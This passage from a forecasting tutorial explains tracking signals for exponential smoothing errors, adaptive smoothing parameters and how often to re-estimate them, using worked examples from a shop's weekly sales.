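When α is too low, errors further apart are correlated too. With α = 0.1 the correlation falls by only a tenth with each extra period of separation. Adding up errors over a longer stretch makes use of this, and that is how a tracking signal works. After each error e, the forecaster updates three numbers:

Q ← Q + e, E ← ce + (1 − c)E, and M ← c|e| + (1 − c)M.

Brown's cumulative signal is Q/M, where Q is the sum of the errors and M is a smoothed absolute error. The smoothed signal, which D. W. Trigg introduced in 1964, is E/M, where E is a smoothed error, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The constant c sets how much weight recent errors get in E and M, as α does for recent data in the forecast. A value of either signal beyond a chosen limit triggers an alarm.

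We can apply both signals to the shop with c = 0.1. Q and E start at zero before week 2, and M starts at 3.6, the average absolute error we would expect with noise of 4 units. Baylor University's *Chapter 10* gives the smoothed signal a limit of 0.5 when c is 0.1 and 0.74 when c is 0.2. For the cumulative signal, we use a limit of 5 only as an illustration.

| Week | Error | Cumulative signal | Smoothed signal |
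|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.94 | −1.3 | −0.07 |
| 8 | +7.75 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 9 | +9.20 | 3.4 | 0.37 |
| 10 | +6.36 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| 11 | +2.09 | 5.5 | 0.496 |
| 12 | +5.67 | 6.6 | 0.56 |

The cumulative signal passes its limit in week 11 and the smoothed signal in week 12. By then the forecast has covered about two-thirds of the jump on its own. Smaller jumps may never cause an alarm. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.1, a jump raises E by at most 27% of the jump's size, so a jump of one standard deviation of the errors raises the smoothed signal to only about 0.3.

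With a higher α, the forecast corrects itself sooner, so the smoothed signal has even less to detect. Gardner (1983), in *Automatic monitoring of forecast errors*, recommended the smoothed signal for α = 0.1 and the cumulative signal for higher values. Later papers differ on which is better in general. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, noted that earlier research had favoured the cumulative signal, while *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found the smoothed signal substantially better by new criteria.

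### What an alarm means

The forecast moves by α times each error, so its total movement since the start is α times Q. In week 12, Q is 27.3, and the forecast has risen by 0.2 × 27.3 = 5.46, from 51 to 56.46. The cumulative signal therefore measures how far the forecast has moved, whether or not the movement was right. After a lasting jump in the data, the signal stays high until someone resets it, even though the forecast is accurate again.

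The cumulative signal also gives alarms when the forecast is working as well as it can. In the local-level model with the best α, the errors are independent, so after n periods the signal is typically about 1.25√n in size, which reaches 5 after 16 periods. The forecaster therefore has to reset the sum regularly or choose a much higher limit.

An alarm matters even if the level has not moved. *Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) showed that even a false alarm correctly indicates a biased forecast, and that the bias can persist for some time. The formula above explains why this is true of the cumulative signal. If the shop's level were still 51 and Q had reached 20 through noise alone, the forecast would be 4 units too high and should be lowered, whereas after a real jump it should be raised further. The signal is the same in both cases, but someone who knows the shop may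 be able to tell them apart.

False alarms also take up people's time. If each product averages one false alarm per hundred weeks, a company that monitors 1,000 products every week gets about ten a week. *Dominant tracking signals* warned that published limits can give false-alarm rates substantially different from the advertised ones, so it is worth testing a limit on past errors before relying on it.

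Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested whether alarms come at useful times. Katz used the smoothed signal to decide when to choose again among up to 12 kinds of exponential smoothing, and also chose again for any series that had gone eight months without a new choice. On 38,134 monthly series, this led to about nine choices per series over 36 months. The forecasts were no more accurate than those from choosing again every four months, at any horizon from 3 to 18 months.

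Part of the problem was that Katz set E and M from the first error after each reset, so the signal began at 1 or −1 and any three errors of the same sign caused an alarm. Three independent errors have the same sign a quarter of the time. Starting E at zero and M at a typical error, as we did for the shop, avoids this, though Katz's test doesn't show whether it would make the alarms useful.

### Parameters that adapt automatically

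In 1967 Trigg and A. G. Leach proposed using the size of the smoothed signal, |E/M|, as α. This makes α rise when the errors share a sign, so that the forecast catches up, and keeps it low when they cancel, so that the forecast stays steady.

The scheme has trouble with outliers. Suppose the forecast is 50, with E = 0, M = 2 and c = 0.2, and the next observation is 70. This could be an outlier, after which the series returns to 50, or a jump, after which it stays at 70. To keep the arithmetic simple, the later observations contain no noise. The table shows the forecast after each observation:

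| Observations since the surprise, including it | Outlier, α = 0.2 | Outlier, adaptive | Jump, α = 0.2 | Jump, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 61.8 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 63.4 | 70.0 |

After the first observation, E is 4 and M is 5.6, so α rises to 0.71. That is nearly ideal if the level has changed. If it hasn't, the next error is −14.3, which almost cancels the first one in E. α then drops to 0.05 just when the forecast most needs correcting, so the forecast stays near 64 for another period.

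Over the five forecasts after the outlier, the adaptive scheme's squared errors total 521, compared with 40 for the fixed α. Over the five after the jump, they total 34, compared with 635. For outliers and jumps of this size, the adaptive scheme does better only if fewer than about 56% of them are outliers.

Delaying the change in α by one period helps a lot. If the surprising observation still gets the old α of 0.2 and the following one gets 0.71, the forecast after two observations is 51.1 for the outlier and 65.4 for the jump.

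The scheme also overreacts to noise when the level is stable. With c = 0.2 and independent errors, |E/M| averages about a third, which is far too high.

### Evidence on adaptive schemes

By 1983, five studies had claimed that adaptive schemes forecast more accurately. The reviewer Ekern re-examined four of them and found no convincing evidence. Gardner examined the fifth, by Chow, in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*. Chow had reported that an adaptive α beat a fixed one on 68 of 69 series. Each period, his scheme made three forecasts, using α, α + 0.05 and α − 0.05, and then adopted the value that gave the smallest error.

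Gardner found that Chow had left the trend term out of the forecast formula. Both versions therefore lagged behind any trend, but the adaptive one could reduce the lag by raising α. With the formula corrected, the adaptive version was more accurate on only one of the four surviving series, the strongly autocorrelated one described earlier. On a series of pure noise around a constant mean, its mean squared error was 692, compared with 587 for a fixed α of 0.1. Four series are too few for a general conclusion, but three large studies had also found little difference between adaptive and fixed smoothing. Gardner still saw a use for adaptive schemes where nobody has time to choose parameters or intervene by hand.

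Later results could be just as unreliable. Gardner's 2005 review describes a seasonal method that sets α equal to the latest absolute percentage error, capped at 1. The method had the best results reported on data from the first M-competition, but it was the worst exponential smoothing method tested on data from the third, and Gardner could find no explanation.

The exception in the review is Taylor's smooth-transition method, published in 2004. It sets

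αₜ = 1/(1 + exp(a + bVₜ)),

where V is a measure of the latest error, such as its square, and a and b are numbers fitted to past data. This logistic formula keeps α between 0 and 1. The sign of b determines how the method responds to surprises. Suppose a = 1.386, which gives α = 0.2 when the error is zero, and V is the squared error. With b = −0.01, an error of 5 raises α to 0.24 and an error of 20 raises it to 0.93, which suits a series with jumps. With b = +0.01, the same errors lower α to 0.16 and 0.005, so the forecast practically ignores an outlier. Trigg and Leach's scheme has no such choice.

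Taylor tested the method on the 1,428 monthly series of the third M-competition, forecasting the last 18 observations of each series one month ahead. The method had the lowest average percentage error, by a statistically significant margin, and the lowest median percentage error. On two other measures it was among the best methods but not clearly ahead. Gardner called it the only adaptive method to have shown a significant improvement over a fixed α.

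To fit b, a forecaster needs past data that contain the kind of surprise they expect in the future. If the data contain only one large error, that error largely determines the sign of b. In Taylor's simulations, the method showed potential when the fitting and test data both contained a jump, or both contained an outlier.

The logistic formula can also use other information. *Integrating Complex Covariate Transformations in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) lets the weight depend on the number of hours since the previous observation. Outliers can be handled separately instead of by changing α. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) extends exponential smoothing to detect and correct outliers as part of the forecasting calculation.

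### How often to re-estimate

*Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (1998) compared ways of setting α on 261 telecommunications series. Estimating α again at every forecast date worked best, followed by estimating it once at the start, and conventional values from the literature came last. A single fixed value chosen from all the series together also performed well. Gardner notes in a review that these series were unusually well behaved, so the ranking may not hold for other data.

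More recent studies suggest that a complete update every period is unnecessary. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) found that keeping the same kind of model and re-estimating only some of its parameters could be at least as accurate as a complete update, with much less computation. In Katz's test on 47,982 monthly series, never changing the kind of model raised the three-month error by only 0.87%, and choosing again every eight months raised it by 0.06%. Katz re-estimated the parameters every month in all these comparisons, so they don't show how often to re-estimate α.

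The standard error of α is a rough guide to how often to re-estimate it. If the true value is 0.2, a second year of monthly data lowers the standard error from 0.17 to 0.12, but a sixth year lowers it only from 0.077 to 0.071. So it makes sense to re-estimate whenever the record has grown by about half, and yearly once it is long. Changing α often also makes forecasts less consistent. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that retraining less often preserved or improved forecast stability in models that learn from many series at once.

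Whether to revise the setting also depends on what has happened recently in the series. Katz simulated series with different disturbances and compared policies for choosing the kind of model. After a lasting jump, choosing again every month worked best. When about 3% of observations were outliers, changing the model only on stronger evidence gave an 11% lower error than choosing monthly, because models chosen from data with outliers tended to be bad. Re-estimating α from such data calls for the same caution.

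### A review procedure

1. **Keep a log.** For each period, record the forecast as originally issued, the outcome, the α in use, any manual adjustment and its reason, and known events. Also record stockouts. Gardner's review notes that they bias estimates of demand, because the shop can't sell what it doesn't have.
2. **Plot the errors before testing them.** Look for a trend, a seasonal pattern, jumps and outliers. The table below lists what each tends to look like.
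3. **After an alarm, ask the expert what happened, when, and whether it will last.** If there was a lasting jump, restart the forecast or widen its uncertainty, as described earlier, and leave α alone. If it was an outlier, correct the observation. Ask the expert about α again only if the series now changes at a different pace, for example because a new competitor keeps changing its prices.
4. **Re-estimate on the schedule above.** Keep the old α if it is still within the range of plausible values from the likelihood, since a change would probably gain little accuracy.

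| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one sign, while sales keep moving the same way | Trend | Add a trend term |
| Same sign in the same months every year | Seasonal cycle | Estimate seasonal effects |
| A burst of one sign that fades | Jump | Ask the expert, then intervene |
| One very large error, then small ones of the opposite sign | Outlier | Correct the observation |
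| Persistent positive correlation without any of these | α too low | Re-estimate, probably upward |
| Persistent negative correlation | α too high | Re-estimate, probably downward |

Trends and seasonal cycles need the most care because they make consecutive errors positively correlated, just as an α that is too low does. With a steady trend, α times the average error estimates the slope for the trend term. If the errors are still positively correlated at α = 1, no α in the usual range will remove the correlation.

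A seasonal cycle and an α that is too low can both make neighbouring errors correlated, but the correlations between errors further apart differ. If a smooth yearly wave accounts for half the variance of a monthly series' errors and independent noise for the rest, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.43, which could be mistaken for a strong reason to raise α. Errors six months apart have a correlation of −0.5, and errors twelve months apart have one of +0.5. An α that is too low can't produce that pattern, because the correlations it causes fade steadily without changing sign.

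Katz also gives a rule for deciding whether a review is worth its cost. The expected saving is the probability that the current model is seriously wrong, multiplied by the loss per period that a change would avoid and by the number of periods it would affect. If the shop's owner sees a 30% chance of avoiding a loss of €20 a week for 26 weeks, the expected saving is €156. That justifies an hour of the owner's time, but probably not a consultant's.
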